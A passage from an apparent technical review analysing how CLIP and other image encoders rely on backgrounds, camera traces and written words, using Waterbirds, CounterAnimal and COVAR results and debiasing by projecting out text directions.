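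Waterbirds has more than one version. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) includes tests on a copy with corrected labels. The paper also changes the mix of species within a conflict group, which substantially lowers worst-group accuracy for most of the training methods it compares. The score for a group such as "waterbirds on land" therefore depends on its mix of easy and hard birds.

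### The same kind of bird on two backgrounds

Worst-group accuracy does not show how many of the errors the background causes. Measuring that requires comparing accuracy on the same kind of bird across both backgrounds. Ranasinghe, McKinzie and colleagues (2022) made this comparison in *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models*. They trained their own CLIP model on fewer image-text pairs than OpenAI's and tested both models on the Waterbirds test set, with three labels to choose from instead of the usual two.

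The last column of the table gives the effect of the background as a change in odds. For example, an accuracy of 80.2% means odds of about 4 to 1, and 48.1% means about 0.93 to 1, so the wrong background divides the odds of a right answer by 4.4.

| Model and bird | Usual background | Wrong background | Drop | Odds divided by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Their CLIP, waterbirds | 80.2% | 48.1% | 32.1 | 4.4 |
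| Their CLIP, landbirds | 71.7% | 38.8% | 32.9 | 4.0 |
| OpenAI's CLIP, waterbirds | 88.3% | 70.1% | 18.2 | 3.2 |
| OpenAI's CLIP, landbirds | 99.1% | 90.5% | 8.6 | 11.6 |
| CLIPpy, waterbirds | 76.9% | 74.9% | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| CLIPpy, landbirds | 84.1% | 80.0% | 4.1 | 1.3 |

In Ranasinghe and colleagues' own CLIP model, a mismatched background lowers accuracy by roughly 30 percentage points for both waterbirds and landbirds. They emphasise the drop for waterbirds, from 80.2% on water to 48.1% on land, but accuracy is lowest for landbirds on water, at 38.8%.

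OpenAI's model loses fewer points than the model trained on fewer pairs, but it does not appear to rely less on backgrounds. The wrong background divides its odds of a correct answer by 3.2 for waterbirds and 11.6 for landbirds, compared with about 4 for both kinds in the other model. OpenAI's model recognises the birds better to begin with, so the same reduction in odds changes fewer of its answers.

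Its worst-group accuracy of 70.1% is also much higher than in the other zero-shot tests of OpenAI's models. The third label cannot explain this, because an extra wrong option cannot raise accuracy. The difference probably comes from how Ranasinghe and colleagues described the classes.

CLIPpy is a modified version of CLIP. Its image encoder starts from DINO's weights instead of random ones, and it summarises an image by taking the highest value of each feature over all positions, so a feature can come from the bird alone. CLIPpy still learns from captions in the usual way, but the background hardly affects its predictions on Waterbirds. The experiment does not separate the effects of the two changes, but it shows that training on captions does not by itself determine how much a model relies on backgrounds.

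### Caption-trained and image-only encoders

One can compare what encoders learned from captions and from images alone by fitting the same kind of classifier to both. Zhang and Ré trained linear probes on CLIP's embeddings of the Waterbirds training images, and Rammohan and colleagues did the same with DINOv2, an image-only model. Both studies used the skewed training set without balancing the groups.

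| Linear probe on Waterbirds | Pre-training | Average | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ResNet-50 | Captions | 93.5% | 7.9% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | Captions | 97.6% | 65.9% |
| DINOv2 ViT-S, 21 million parameters | Images only | 88.7% | 72.7% |
| DINOv2 ViT-G, 1.1 billion parameters | Images only | 97.8% | 92.8% |

The image-only models do better. Even the smallest DINOv2 model has higher worst-group accuracy than CLIP ViT-L/14, which is many times larger. If captions taught an encoder to represent birds and largely ignore backgrounds, one would expect CLIP to do better.

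However, CLIP learned from captioned web images, while DINOv2 learned from a separate, curated collection. Their training methods also differ in ways other than the use of text. Any of these differences could explain DINOv2's higher scores, so the scores are evidence that captions are not necessary for a good result, but not that captions do harm.

The results also depend on how the probe is trained. Zhang and Ré limited training to 100 passes over the data and stopped it where worst-group validation accuracy was highest. Rammohan and colleagues fitted a logistic regression, which is also a linear classifier but may have had different settings. When You and colleagues adapted CLIP's ResNet-50 to Waterbirds with ordinary training, apparently by adjusting only its last projection layer, it reached 45.6% on the worst group instead of 7.9%. If two ways of training a classifier on the same encoder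 can differ by 38 points, the small DINOv2 model's 7-point lead means little. The large model's 27-point lead is stronger evidence, but it isn't conclusive.

You et al. also plotted CLIP's embeddings of Waterbirds images in two dimensions. The images separated more clearly by background than by bird type, both before and after ordinary training. Such plots can distort distances, but this one is consistent with the low scores of the zero-shot classifiers and the ResNet-50 probe.

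Their results with ordinary training also allow a rough comparison with the network of Sagawa and colleagues, which started from ImageNet labels.

| After ordinary training | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst | CelebA, average | CelebA, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ResNet-50 | 94.1% | 45.6% | 93.9% | 52.8% |
| CLIP ViT | 97.6% | 57.9% | 94.3% | 23.3% |
| ImageNet ResNet-50 | 97.3% | 60.0% | 94.8% | 41.1% |

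CLIP's ResNet-50 has lower worst-group accuracy than the ImageNet network on Waterbirds but higher on CelebA, while CLIP's ViT has lower worst-group accuracy on both. Sagawa and colleagues trained the whole network, though, so this comparison is not a strict test of the encoders.

Supervised networks may also be a weak baseline. In *How Robust is Unsupervised Representation Learning to Distribution Shift?*, Shi, Torr and colleagues (2022) compared them with two kinds of network trained without labels, self-supervised models and autoencoders (which learn to reconstruct their input). The embeddings learned without labels generalised better under a wide range of artificial and realistic shifts. An advantage of caption-trained models over supervised ones would therefore not by itself show that the captions helped, since leaving out class labels may have the same effect.

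One comparison in *A²* does hold the images fixed, but it tests the effect of class labels, not captions. It uses DeiT and DINO models with the same small architecture, both trained on ImageNet, DeiT with labels and DINO without. DINO's attention falls mostly on the main object, while DeiT's is poorly placed. However, the location of attention is an imperfect guide to accuracy. Attention is less concentrated on the object in the largest DINOv2 model than in the smallest, yet the largest model's probe has a worst-group accuracy 20 points higher. In DINOv3, a later version, the share of attention inside the box around the bird also falls with model size, from 76.7% at 21 million parameters to 57.7% at 6.7 billion.

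The missing experiment would train two encoders on the same images, one with captions and one without, then fit identical probes to both and report results for every group. Liu and colleagues trained such a pair but tested them on other datasets. Gowda and colleagues reported results for every group but did not use captions.

### Results beyond Waterbirds

Waterbirds may be an unusually hard test for caption-trained models. Rammohan and colleagues also compared zero-shot OpenCLIP with linear probes on DINOv2 on four other benchmarks. Two are versions of Spawrious, a set of computer-generated pictures of dog breeds whose usual backgrounds change between training and test. In the one-to-one version each breed has its own background, and in the many-to-many version several breeds share several backgrounds. The other two benchmarks use real photographs, one of cats and dogs and the other of eight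 kinds of animal, with different surroundings in training and test. The table gives worst-group accuracy for every benchmark except the eight-animal one, for which it gives worst-class accuracy.

| Benchmark | OpenCLIP ViT-L/14, zero-shot | DINOv2 ViT-S, linear probe | DINOv2 ViT-G, linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spawrious, one-to-one | 82.0% | 71.7% | 77.7% |
| Spawrious, many-to-many | 82.1% | 25.0% | 52.4% |
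| Waterbirds | 46.9% | 72.7% | 92.8% |
| Cats and dogs | 88.8% | 56.0% | 76.8% |
| Eight animals | 58.8% | 63.2% | 75.9% |

OpenCLIP is ahead on three of the five benchmarks, by as much as 30 points over the larger DINOv2 model, but it is 46 points behind on Waterbirds. The Waterbirds result alone would therefore be a misleading guide to the other sets, and vice versa.

In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained more than 10,000 models with 20 training algorithms on 12 datasets of images, text and medical data. The algorithms improved accuracy on neglected groups under some types of shift but not others. They also found that higher worst-group accuracy can come with worse results on other important measures, so a ranking by worst-group accuracy alone can be misleading.

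### The biased training set that CLIP never saw

The OpenCLIP and DINOv2 results measure different things, because only the DINOv2 probes learned from the skewed training images. The DINOv2 scores show how well the probes avoided relying on the correlation in those images, while the OpenCLIP scores reflect what the model learned from web data.

In Zhang and Ré's tests on CelebA, CLIP's ResNet-50 got 74.0% on the worst group as a zero-shot classifier. A linear probe on the same embeddings got only 11.9%, although its average accuracy was higher (94.7% instead of 81.9%). The zero-shot classifier does better on the worst group because it did not learn from CelebA's training set, in which under 1% of the images show blond men. Its 74.0% is therefore not comparable with the 41.1% of the supervised network, which did learn from that set.

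The comparison can also be unfair to zero-shot classifiers, which are given only the word "waterbird", while a supervised network gets thousands of labelled examples of what the benchmark means by it. Ranasinghe and colleagues consider raw accuracy difficult to compare for this reason, so they compare the drops in accuracy between backgrounds instead. They report drops of 4 to 8 points for the best supervised methods against spurious features.

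Sagawa and colleagues built a link between birds and backgrounds into the Waterbirds training set, but zero-shot CLIP is not trained on that set. If the wrong background makes CLIP misclassify a third more of the birds, it must have learned the association from its web data.

### An unusual word

Web captions are more likely to name a bird's species or just say "bird" than to call it a "waterbird", and "landbird" is rarer still. CLIP may recognise a gull without having learned to associate it with the word "waterbird". That word also contains "water", which may give its text vector a component for actual water.

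Living-17, another of Zhang and Ré's benchmarks, shows that a badly matched class name can sharply lower a group's accuracy even when no spurious feature was designed into the data. Its broad classes are made up of finer ones, such as an ape class that includes gibbons and gorillas. Zero-shot CLIP averaged about 87%, but its accuracy on the worst of the finer classes was 6.0% with ResNet-50 and 4.0% with ViT-L/14. Linear probes on the same embeddings raised these figures to 53.3% and 84.0%. The embeddings contained much of the information needed to classify these groups, but comparing them with the text vectors for the broad classes did not recover it.

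ViT-L/14 seems to have a similar problem on Waterbirds. Its worst-group accuracy was 25.7% with text descriptions and 65.9% with a linear probe, even though the probe learned from the skewed training set. But for ResNet-50, the probe lowered worst-group accuracy from 36.6% to 7.9%, so vocabulary is not the main problem in every model.

When Rammohan and colleagues cropped each image to the region that a small DINOv2 model attended to most, OpenCLIP's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 46.9% to 64.5%. OpenCLIP still misclassified more than a third of the worst group, even with much of the background gone. Bad crops or leftover background may explain some of those errors, but the class names probably explain a good part of them. On cats and dogs, where accuracy was already 88.8% with the full images, cropping changed nothing. Rammohan and colleagues attribute OpenCLIP's good result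 there to how firmly its pre-training links the words "cat" and "dog" to images.

Errors from misunderstanding class names are hard to separate from errors caused by reliance on the background, because a model that understands the names poorly loses more accuracy when the background is wrong. If the wrong background always divides the odds of a right answer by 4, a model that gets 95% of birds right on their usual background (odds of 19 to 1) falls to 83% on the wrong one, while a model that starts at 80% (4 to 1) falls to 50%. The background has the same effect on the odds in both cases, but accuracy drops by 12 points in the first and 30 in the second. A model that did not understand "waterbird" but could recognize water would do very well on the usual backgrounds and fail completely on the conflict groups, just like a model that could recognize the birds but relied on the background instead.

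This may partly explain CLIP's better results on CelebA, where the class is "blond hair", a common phrase for something plainly visible. But CelebA also has a different spurious feature, so comparing the two benchmarks does not isolate the effect of the wording. A cleaner test would keep the Waterbirds images but ask for the species, and count an answer as correct if that species belongs to the right class.

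### Pasted birds

Waterbirds images are composites, so the birds can have visible edges, and their size and lighting may not fit the scene. CLIP learned mostly from ordinary web images and may recognise such a bird less reliably than one in a real photograph. As in the earlier calculation, weaker evidence from the bird gives the background more influence. CLIP's worst-group accuracy may therefore be lower on Waterbirds than on photographs of real ducks in fields.

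This affects the accuracy drop between backgrounds less than it affects worst-group accuracy, because Sagawa and colleagues pasted birds onto backgrounds in all four groups. The effect may still differ somewhat between backgrounds, since a cut-out gull could blend into a seascape better than into a bamboo forest.

Trained models can also exploit regularities in how the images were put together, such as birds tending to be near the centre. On test images with off-centre birds, Rammohan and colleagues found that iFAM, a method that trains a network to attend to the right parts of an image, lost 18.2 points of worst-group accuracy. Their own cropping method, which uses the attention of a frozen model, lost 10.6 points.

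CLIP's sensitivity to surroundings extends beyond images of birds pasted onto backgrounds. *Representation-Level Counterfactual Calibration for Debiased Zero-Shot Recognition* (2025) reports substantial drops in CLIP's accuracy when an object's background or the other objects around it change. The CounterAnimal benchmark tests for the same weakness using real animal photographs instead of composites.

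A model that improves on Waterbirds can also develop a new weakness. Li and colleagues found in 2023 that reducing a model's reliance on one spurious feature can increase its reliance on another, which *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) calls the Whac-a-Mole effect.

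## Spurious features learned from web captions

Zero-shot CLIP can learn a spurious feature from web data even if nobody built that feature into a dataset. Detecting anything in an image that helps narrow down its caption lowers CLIP's training loss. For example, polar bears usually appear on snow. Suppose 1% of the images in a batch of 32,768 show snow, and the text encoder can identify their captions from words such as "skiing" and "polar bear". Detecting the snow in one of these images narrows the choice to about 328 captions and reduces the loss for that image from 10.4 to 5.8. As with the cows on grass, the captions don't have to mention the background.

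Captions can lead a model to link a background to any word people use, while class labels can create this kind of shortcut only for the listed classes. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, prove for a linear model that CLIP's loss does not remove a strong background feature. They also built a test set, CounterAnimal, to find such features in real photographs.

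### How CounterAnimal was built

Wang and colleagues searched iNaturalist, a site where people share wildlife observations, for animals that are also ImageNet classes, and collected the latest 300 to 800 photographs of each. They removed unclear pictures by hand, including those where the animal filled little of the frame. Then they labelled the rest by background, such as snow, grass, water or sky.

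To choose the groups, they ran one CLIP model, a ViT-B/32 trained on LAION-400M, as a zero-shot classifier with all 1,000 ImageNet class names as possible answers. They kept an animal if the model's accuracy differed by more than 5 points between backgrounds. The easy group contains photographs with the background on which the model did best, and the hard group contains those with the background on which it did worst. The resulting dataset has 45 animal classes, with 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard photographs. The table gives this model's accuracy for five of the animals.

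| Animal | Easy background | Accuracy | Hard background | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polar bear | Snow | 97.6% | Grass | 70.9% |
| Vulture | Sky | 87.8% | Tree | 41.8% |
| Dung beetle | Earth | 56.9% | Human hand | 17.0% |
| Arctic fox | Snow | 67.5% | Grass | 26.1% |
| Water snake | Water | 68.9% | Ground | 1.2% |

If CLIP learned these links from the web, the easy backgrounds should be more common there. To check this, Wang and colleagues used a search tool for LAION-5B, a larger collection of web images, and counted the backgrounds among the 100 images closest to each animal's name. They found 17 polar bears on snow and one on grass. Of the 44 animals they list, the easy background was more common for 36 and the hard one was more common for seven, with one tie.

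Some of the largest drops need another explanation, though. The search found 34 images of water snakes on water and 29 on the ground, a difference far too small to explain a fall from 68.9% to 1.2%. The name may be responsible, since it contains the word "water", as "waterbird" does. The search found slightly more images of arctic foxes on grass than on snow. Arctic foxes are white in winter and mostly brown in summer, so a fox on grass often looks different, and the coat may be causing the model's failures instead of the background.

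### Model size and filtered data

Other CLIP models also do worse on the hard group. The table gives results for several of them, and its last column shows the odds measure used earlier for Waterbirds. DataComp-1B and DFN-2B are web collections filtered strictly for quality, and DFN-5B is a larger version of DFN-2B.

| CLIP model | Training data | Easy | Hard | Drop | Odds divided by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
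| ViT-B/32, used to choose the groups | LAION-400M | 67.1% | 37.0% | 30.2 | 3.5 |
| ViT-B/32 | LAION-2B | 72.9% | 48.7% | 24.2 | 2.8 |
| ViT-B/16 | LAION-400M | 73.1% | 52.2% | 20.9 | 2.5 |
| ViT-B/16 | LAION-2B | 73.2% | 53.2% | 20.0 | 2.4 |
| ViT-B/16 | OpenAI | 73.1% | 56.6% | 16.5 | 2.1 |
| ViT-B/16 | DataComp-1B | 80.4% | 64.2% | 16.1 | 2.3 |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION-400M | 80.9% | 63.3% | 17.6 | 2.5 |
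| ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 82.2% | 66.3% | 16.0 | 2.4 |
| ViT-L/14 | OpenAI | 85.4% | 70.3% | 15.1 | 2.5 |
| ViT-L/14 | DFN-2B | 90.8% | 80.6% | 10.2 | 2.4 |
| ViT-L/14 | DataComp-1B | 89.3% | 79.9% | 9.4 | 2.1 |
| ViT-bigG/14 | LAION-2B | 87.6% | 77.0% | 10.6 | 2.1 |
| ViT-H/14, larger input images | DFN-5B | 90.2% | 83.7% | 6.6 | 1.8 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that larger models and better data reduce the drop, while more data of the same quality has little effect. On LAION-2B, the drop falls from 24.2 points for the smallest model to 10.6 for the largest. Replacing LAION-2B with the smaller but filtered DataComp-1B lowers it by 6.6 points for ViT-L/14. Going from 400 million LAION pairs to two billion lowers it by only 0.9 points for ViT-B/16 and 1.6 for ViT-L/14.

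The amount of data may matter more than this comparison suggests. A ViT-B/16 trained on a 140-million-pair subset of DataComp has a drop of 21.7 points, compared with 16.1 for one trained on the full set. But the full-set model also trained for longer, so the difference isn't due to the number of distinct pairs alone.

Much of the improvement comes from recognising the animals better in general. For ViT-L/14, training on DataComp-1B instead of LAION-400M cuts the accuracy drop from easy to hard photographs from 17.6 to 9.4 points, but the hard background still divides the odds of a right answer by 2.1, compared with 2.5 for LAION-400M. If the LAION-400M model had DataComp's 89.3% accuracy on easy photographs and kept its own factor of 2.5, it would get about 77.3% on hard ones, a drop of 12.0 points. So 5.6 of the 8.2 points gained come from higher accuracy overall and 2.6 from a smaller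 effect of the background. The gain is equally useful for identifying polar bears on grass whatever its source, but this split makes it weaker evidence that filtering removes the link between polar bears and snow.

### Are ImageNet models more robust?

The paper claims that models trained on ImageNet labels are more robust than CLIP to the spurious features in CounterAnimal. Their accuracy drops range from 7.7 points for ConvNeXt-L, a large modern network, to 20.3 for AlexNet, with ResNet-50 at 15.4. An ImageNet-trained ViT-B/16 loses 10.0 points, while CLIP models with the same architecture lose 14.4 to 20.9.

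The ranges overlap, since the CLIP models trained on the best-filtered data have smaller drops than most of the ImageNet models. The ViT-H/14 trained on DFN-5B has the smallest drop and the highest accuracy on hard photographs. Zero-shot CLIP is also at a disadvantage here, as on Waterbirds, because the possible answers are ImageNet's own class names, some as unusual as "water ouzel".

The main problem is that the groups were chosen by picking the backgrounds on which a CLIP model does best and worst, which favours models that make different mistakes from that model. Chance also affects which animals were kept. An average class has about 159 easy and 132 hard photographs, so the standard error of the difference in accuracy between them is about 5 points, as large as the threshold for keeping an animal.

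Wang and colleagues tested this by repeating the procedure with an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 in place of CLIP. On the resulting version, CounterAnimal-I, accuracy falls by 12.7 to 27.7 points for ImageNet models and by 9.4 to 21.0 points for CLIP models. The next table compares accuracy on the hard photographs in both versions. It groups each ImageNet model with the CLIP models that come within one point of its accuracy on the easy photographs.

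| ImageNet model | Hard, groups chosen with CLIP | Matching CLIP models | Hard, groups chosen with ResNet-50 | Matching CLIP models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 56.1% | 48.7–56.6% | 46.7% | 53.2–56.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 66.1% | 61.7–66.3% | 53.0% | 67.6–68.4% |
| ViT-B/16 | 75.0% | 70.3–73.1% | 66.6% | 68.2–71.6% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 81.5% | 79.1–79.9% | 77.2% | 79.7% |

ImageNet models usually do slightly better when CLIP's mistakes define the groups, and they do worse when an ImageNet model's mistakes do. ViT-B/16 allows a direct comparison because the ImageNet version and the CLIP version trained on DFN-2B have similar accuracy on easy photographs. Averaged over both versions of the test, accuracy drops by 14.2 points for the ImageNet model and 14.5 points for the CLIP model. These results support neither the claim that ImageNet models rely less on backgrounds in general nor the claim that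 training on captions reduces this reliance.

Wang and colleagues interpret the reversal as a sign that the two kinds of training data contain different spurious features. This is probably partly true. In a short comparison, the two procedures chose the same pair of backgrounds for vultures and iguanas, but different pairs for most of the other animals. However, most CLIP models have similar drops on both versions. The ViT-L/14 trained on LAION-2B, for instance, loses 16.0 points on one and 15.8 on the other. If CounterAnimal captured features peculiar to CLIP, CLIP models should do clearly worse on it than on CounterAnimal-I.

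The paper also tests LLaVA and MiniGPT-4, which connect an image encoder from CLIP to a language model. To save computation, it gave these models only the 20 most confusable names for each animal to choose from. The CLIP results printed beside theirs repeat the figures for 1,000 names, so the table below uses the correct figures from the paper's appendix.

| Model, 20 possible names | Easy | Hard | Drop |
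|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | 48.0% | 39.7% | 8.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 40.1% | 30.1% | 10.0 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, LAION-400M | 82.3% | 64.9% | 17.4 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, OpenAI | 86.4% | 72.1% | 14.3 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, DataComp-1B | 90.1% | 80.5% | 9.7 |

LLaVA and MiniGPT-4 lose little accuracy when the background changes, but they get more than half of even the easy photographs wrong, so they have less accuracy to lose. These results provide little evidence on whether adding a language model reduces reliance on backgrounds.

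### What COVAR corrects

CounterAnimal treats the whole difference between its groups as an effect of the background. But a vulture against the sky is usually flying, and a vulture in a tree is perching, so the animal's pose differs too. In *Concept Regions Matter*, Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025) try to separate these causes, first by examining CLIP's errors on CounterAnimal and then with a new benchmark, COVAR.

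Their method divides an image into regions by clustering the embeddings of its patches. It hides one region at a time from the rest of the network and measures how far the similarity between the image and the predicted class name falls. A segmentation model outlines the objects in the foreground. If the regions that matter most lie mainly outside these outlines, the method attributes the error to the background. For the other errors, it uses a language model to judge whether the predicted and correct classes look very similar, as chimpanzees and siamangs do.

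A CLIP ViT-B/16 misclassified 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones. The method attributes 6.2% of the errors on easy photographs and 7.3% of those on hard ones to the background. Background-driven errors therefore affect about 2.0% of all easy photographs and 3.4% of all hard ones, and explain only 1.4 points of the 14.5-point gap in error rate between the groups. Confusion between similar animals accounts for 60.4% of the errors.

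This probably underestimates the influence of backgrounds. The method measures what supports the predicted name, but the prediction depends on the difference in similarity between that name and the right one. Suppose a snake adds 0.20 to the image's similarity with each of two snake names, and bare ground adds another 0.02 to the wrong one. The ground then causes the error, but hiding the snake lowers the similarity with the wrong name far more than hiding the ground does, so the method would record a confusion between similar animals. Backgrounds therefore probably cause between a tenth and all of the drop.

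COVAR controls the background directly. Agarwal and colleagues took 50 ImageNet photographs from each of 33 classes, including animals, vehicles and furniture. They used an image-editing model to place each object in front of 20 backgrounds, such as a beach, a living room and a railway track. They then varied the object's size, the viewpoint and other properties in copies of these 33,000 edited images, for a total of 396,000.

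CLIP's ViT-B/16 was on average 23.8 points less accurate on the 33,000 images with new backgrounds than on the original photographs. Accuracy hardly changed for chimpanzees and warplanes but fell by more than 50 points for slugs and water ouzels. Railway tracks often led CLIP to predict "locomotive" or "bullet train", whatever the object was. Some of the average drop may come from flaws in the edited images, since the original photographs had not gone through the editing model.

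Agarwal and colleagues tested 18 models, including some from the SigLIP family, which are trained with the variant of CLIP's loss that is computed on each image-text pair separately. The table gives some of the results on the images with new backgrounds. The last column converts background-driven errors from a share of all errors to a share of all images.

| Model | Training data | Accuracy | Background-driven, share of errors | Share of all images |
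|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | OpenAI | 47.9% | 14.0% | 7.3% |
| ViT-B/32 | DataComp-1B | 55.8% | 23.6% | 10.4% |
| ViT-B/16 | OpenAI | 52.2% | 15.6% | 7.5% |
| ViT-B/16 | DataComp-1B | 55.7% | 14.2% | 6.3% |
| ViT-L/14 | OpenAI | 56.5% | 17.1% | 7.4% |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 59.7% | 16.9% | 6.8% |
| ViT-L/14 | DataComp-1B | 62.2% | 15.7% | 5.9% |
| ViT-bigG/14 | LAION-2B | 61.6% | 17.8% | 6.8% |
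| ViT-H/14, larger input images | DFN-5B | 65.2% | 15.9% | 5.5% |
| SigLIP 2, ViT-B/32 | WebLI | 54.8% | 36.0% | 16.3% |

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that curated data reduces reliance on backgrounds and that size alone does not. Their figures support the second point better than the first. Among the models trained on LAION-2B, ViT-L/14 and the much larger ViT-bigG/14 both make background-driven errors on 6.8% of images, although the larger model's drop on CounterAnimal is a third smaller. The ViT-L/14 trained on DataComp-1B has slightly lower figures than the one trained on LAION-2B. But the ViT-B/32 trained on DataComp makes more background-driven errors than OpenAI's, despite being more accurate.

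The size of the object matters more than either. When Agarwal and colleagues extended the background so that the object took up less of the picture, the share of errors driven by the background rose from 15.6% to 33.9% for OpenAI's ViT-B/16. The model also made more errors overall, so background-driven errors rose from 7.5% to 25.4% of all images. CounterAnimal leaves out photographs with small animals, so it may miss the cases where CLIP depends most on the background.

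COVAR does not show whether captions cause the poor performance, because Agarwal and colleagues tested only models trained on image-text pairs. An ImageNet classifier might do just as badly on an image of a slug in a living room.

### Written words

Web captions often repeat words visible in the picture, for example on book covers, shop signs and packaging, so a model can easily find the right caption by recognising those words. In 2021, Goh and colleagues at OpenAI showed that this can mislead CLIP. When they attached a handwritten label reading "iPod" to an apple, CLIP classified the apple as an iPod. Such manipulations are called typographic attacks.

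Writing in an image is a spurious feature when it merely accompanies the object, unlike the title on a book's cover, which is the best evidence of which book it is. For example, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) mention in *Invisible Shortcuts* that cardboard boxes in LAION images often come with watermarks. A model can then learn to treat a watermark as a sign of a box.

An image-only encoder can also use writing to match two crops of the same photograph, but nothing in its training links the letters of "iPod" to the device. The label on the apple would affect a linear probe on such an encoder only if the probe's own training images had similar labels. Consistent with this, Liu and colleagues found that shared text makes images more similar for CLIP than for DINO, although image-only encoders can also learn to use text, given enough images.

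### Traces of the camera

Ramos and colleagues found that CLIP's embeddings contain traces of cameras and image processing that, unlike watermarks, people usually can't see. Stojnić and colleagues propose that CLIP encodes these traces both because its training alters images only weakly and because information about the camera helps to predict the caption. In LAION, for example, photographs with captions about football tend to have longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land, and exposure times differ between pictures of birds and kitchens.

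They tested this on about 40 million LAION images that still had their camera data. A topic model sorted the captions into 6,238 topics. They then drew three training sets of 6.4 million images each, varying how strongly topics and camera settings were linked. They measured the link with Cramér's V, which is 0 if two properties are unrelated and 1 if one determines the other. It was 0.396 in the first set, 0.255 in the second, which kept LAION's natural link, and 0.166 in the third.

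Stojnić and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with CLIP's loss on each set. To measure how much the camera distracts a model, they gave it a photograph taken with, say, a smartphone and had it find a picture of the same subject taken with a digital camera. The wrong pictures came from smartphones in one condition and from digital cameras in the other. A larger difference in success between the two conditions means that the camera has more effect on which images the model treats as similar. Training on the set with the strongest link consistently increased this difference, and training on the set with the weakest link tended to reduce it. The model trained on the set with the weakest link was also the best at recognising ImageNet classes. Two other network architectures gave similar results.

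Labels can have the same effect as captions. When Stojnić and colleagues compressed ImageNet's training images so that each class tended to have its own JPEG setting, supervised networks became more sensitive to compression and better at predicting how an image had been resized and which company had made the camera. The networks had apparently learned to use faint processing traces in general.

According to Stojnić and colleagues, image-only models such as DINO are less sensitive to these traces, though not immune, because they train without captions or labels that could be predicted from the camera. DINO's strong image alterations may also be responsible, since such alterations can reduce the sensitivity without any change in supervision, as the table shows for a ResNet-50 trained on ordinary ImageNet labels. The three middle columns give the difference in accuracy between when the traces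 favour the right answer and when they favour a wrong one.

| Training | JPEG | Resizing | Camera | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2.7 | 4.2 | 3.5 | 78.2% |
| With added colour changes, greyscale and blur | 1.4 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 77.3% |
| Standard, with a corrective layer added afterwards | 0.8 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 77.2% |
| Both | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.6 | 76.5% |

The added alterations, which DINOv2 also uses, roughly halve the effect of the traces. Much of the difference between CLIP and DINO could therefore come from how their training alters images. A fair comparison would have to use the same alterations for both, and these experiments don't include one.

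The same alterations raised the network's accuracy from 34.5% to 37.7% on ImageNet-R and from 26.4% to 30.0% on ImageNet-Sketch. These gains may have little to do with cameras, because training on greyscale images also makes a network depend less on colour, which the sketches lack.

The corrective layer, a linear layer on top of a frozen encoder, is a better test. It is trained to make an image's JPEG setting hard to predict while keeping the embedding close to the original. For many encoders, it improved accuracy on these two test sets and on artificially distorted images. The gains were largest for CLIP-type models and a supervised ConvNeXt, which were the models most sensitive to the traces. DINOv2 sometimes became less accurate.

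## How prompts, linear probes and fine-tuning change the result

The same image encoder can give a fairly robust classifier or a very fragile one. The table shows four Waterbirds classifiers that all use CLIP's frozen ResNet-50. Chuang, Jampani and colleagues (2023) report these figures in *Debiasing Vision-Language Models via Biased Prompts*. They took the figures for the two trained classifiers from Zhang and Ré.

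| Classifier on the same embeddings | Average | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 93.5% | 7.9% |
| Zero-shot | 77.3% | 39.6% |
| Zero-shot, with the background removed from the text vectors | 78.7% | 74.0% |
| Contrastive adapter | 89.4% | 83.7% |

The adapter is a small network that Zhang and Ré placed on top of the embeddings and trained to bring images of the same class closer together. The encoder did not change, so the embeddings must already have held enough information about the birds, though the linear probe used little of it.

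This fits Xue and colleagues' argument that a classifier fitted to labelled images loses the benefit of captions.

A calculation with their two-class model shows how much this matters. Suppose that the background fits the class in 95% of the training images, every caption describes the animal, the core feature varies with standard deviation 1, and the spurious feature hardly varies within each kind of background. The zero-shot classifier then gives the core feature a weight of 2 and the background a weight of 0.9, and gets about 71% of the conflict images right. A least-squares probe on the same two features weights the core feature and the background in the ratio 0.19 to 0.9, and gets almost none of the conflict images right. Those weights fit the training set best, because the background predicts the label there more reliably than the core feature does.

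### Removing a feature by naming it

Training with captions also makes a new kind of repair possible. Images and texts share one space, so the embedding of a phrase about water backgrounds gives a direction that roughly represents water in images. Chuang and colleagues put the embeddings of such phrases into the columns of a matrix V and compute

P = I − V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ.

Multiplying a vector by P removes its part along the columns of V and leaves the rest unchanged. The classifier then uses Pw_c in place of the text vector w_c for each class. Projecting the image embedding u instead gives the same scores, apart from rescaling, because u·(Pw_c) = (Pu)·w_c.

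*Zero-Shot Robustification of Zero-Shot Models* (Adila, Shin and colleagues, 2023) gives a two-dimensional example. The first coordinate is positive for water and negative for land, and the second is positive for landbird and negative for waterbird. A landbird on water has the embedding (0.7, 0.3). The text vector is (−0.4, 0.6) for "landbird" and (0.4, −0.6) for "waterbird". The image scores −0.28 + 0.18 = −0.10 for "landbird" and +0.10 for "waterbird", so the classifier wrongly labels it a waterbird.

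If the phrase about water has the embedding (1, 0), P sets the first coordinate to zero. The image becomes (0, 0.3), and its score for "landbird" rises to 0.18, which makes the prediction correct. The embeddings of real phrases are less exact. The table shows the score for "landbird" after removing different directions, where a positive score means a correct prediction. The third row uses Adila and colleagues' example of an imperfect phrase, and the fourth adds a worse one.

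| Direction removed | Landbird on water | Landbird on land |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.10 | 0.46 |
| (1, 0), water only | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| (0.9, 0.1), nearly water only | 0.14 | 0.24 |
| (0.8, −0.6), water and waterbirds | 0.16 | −0.04 |

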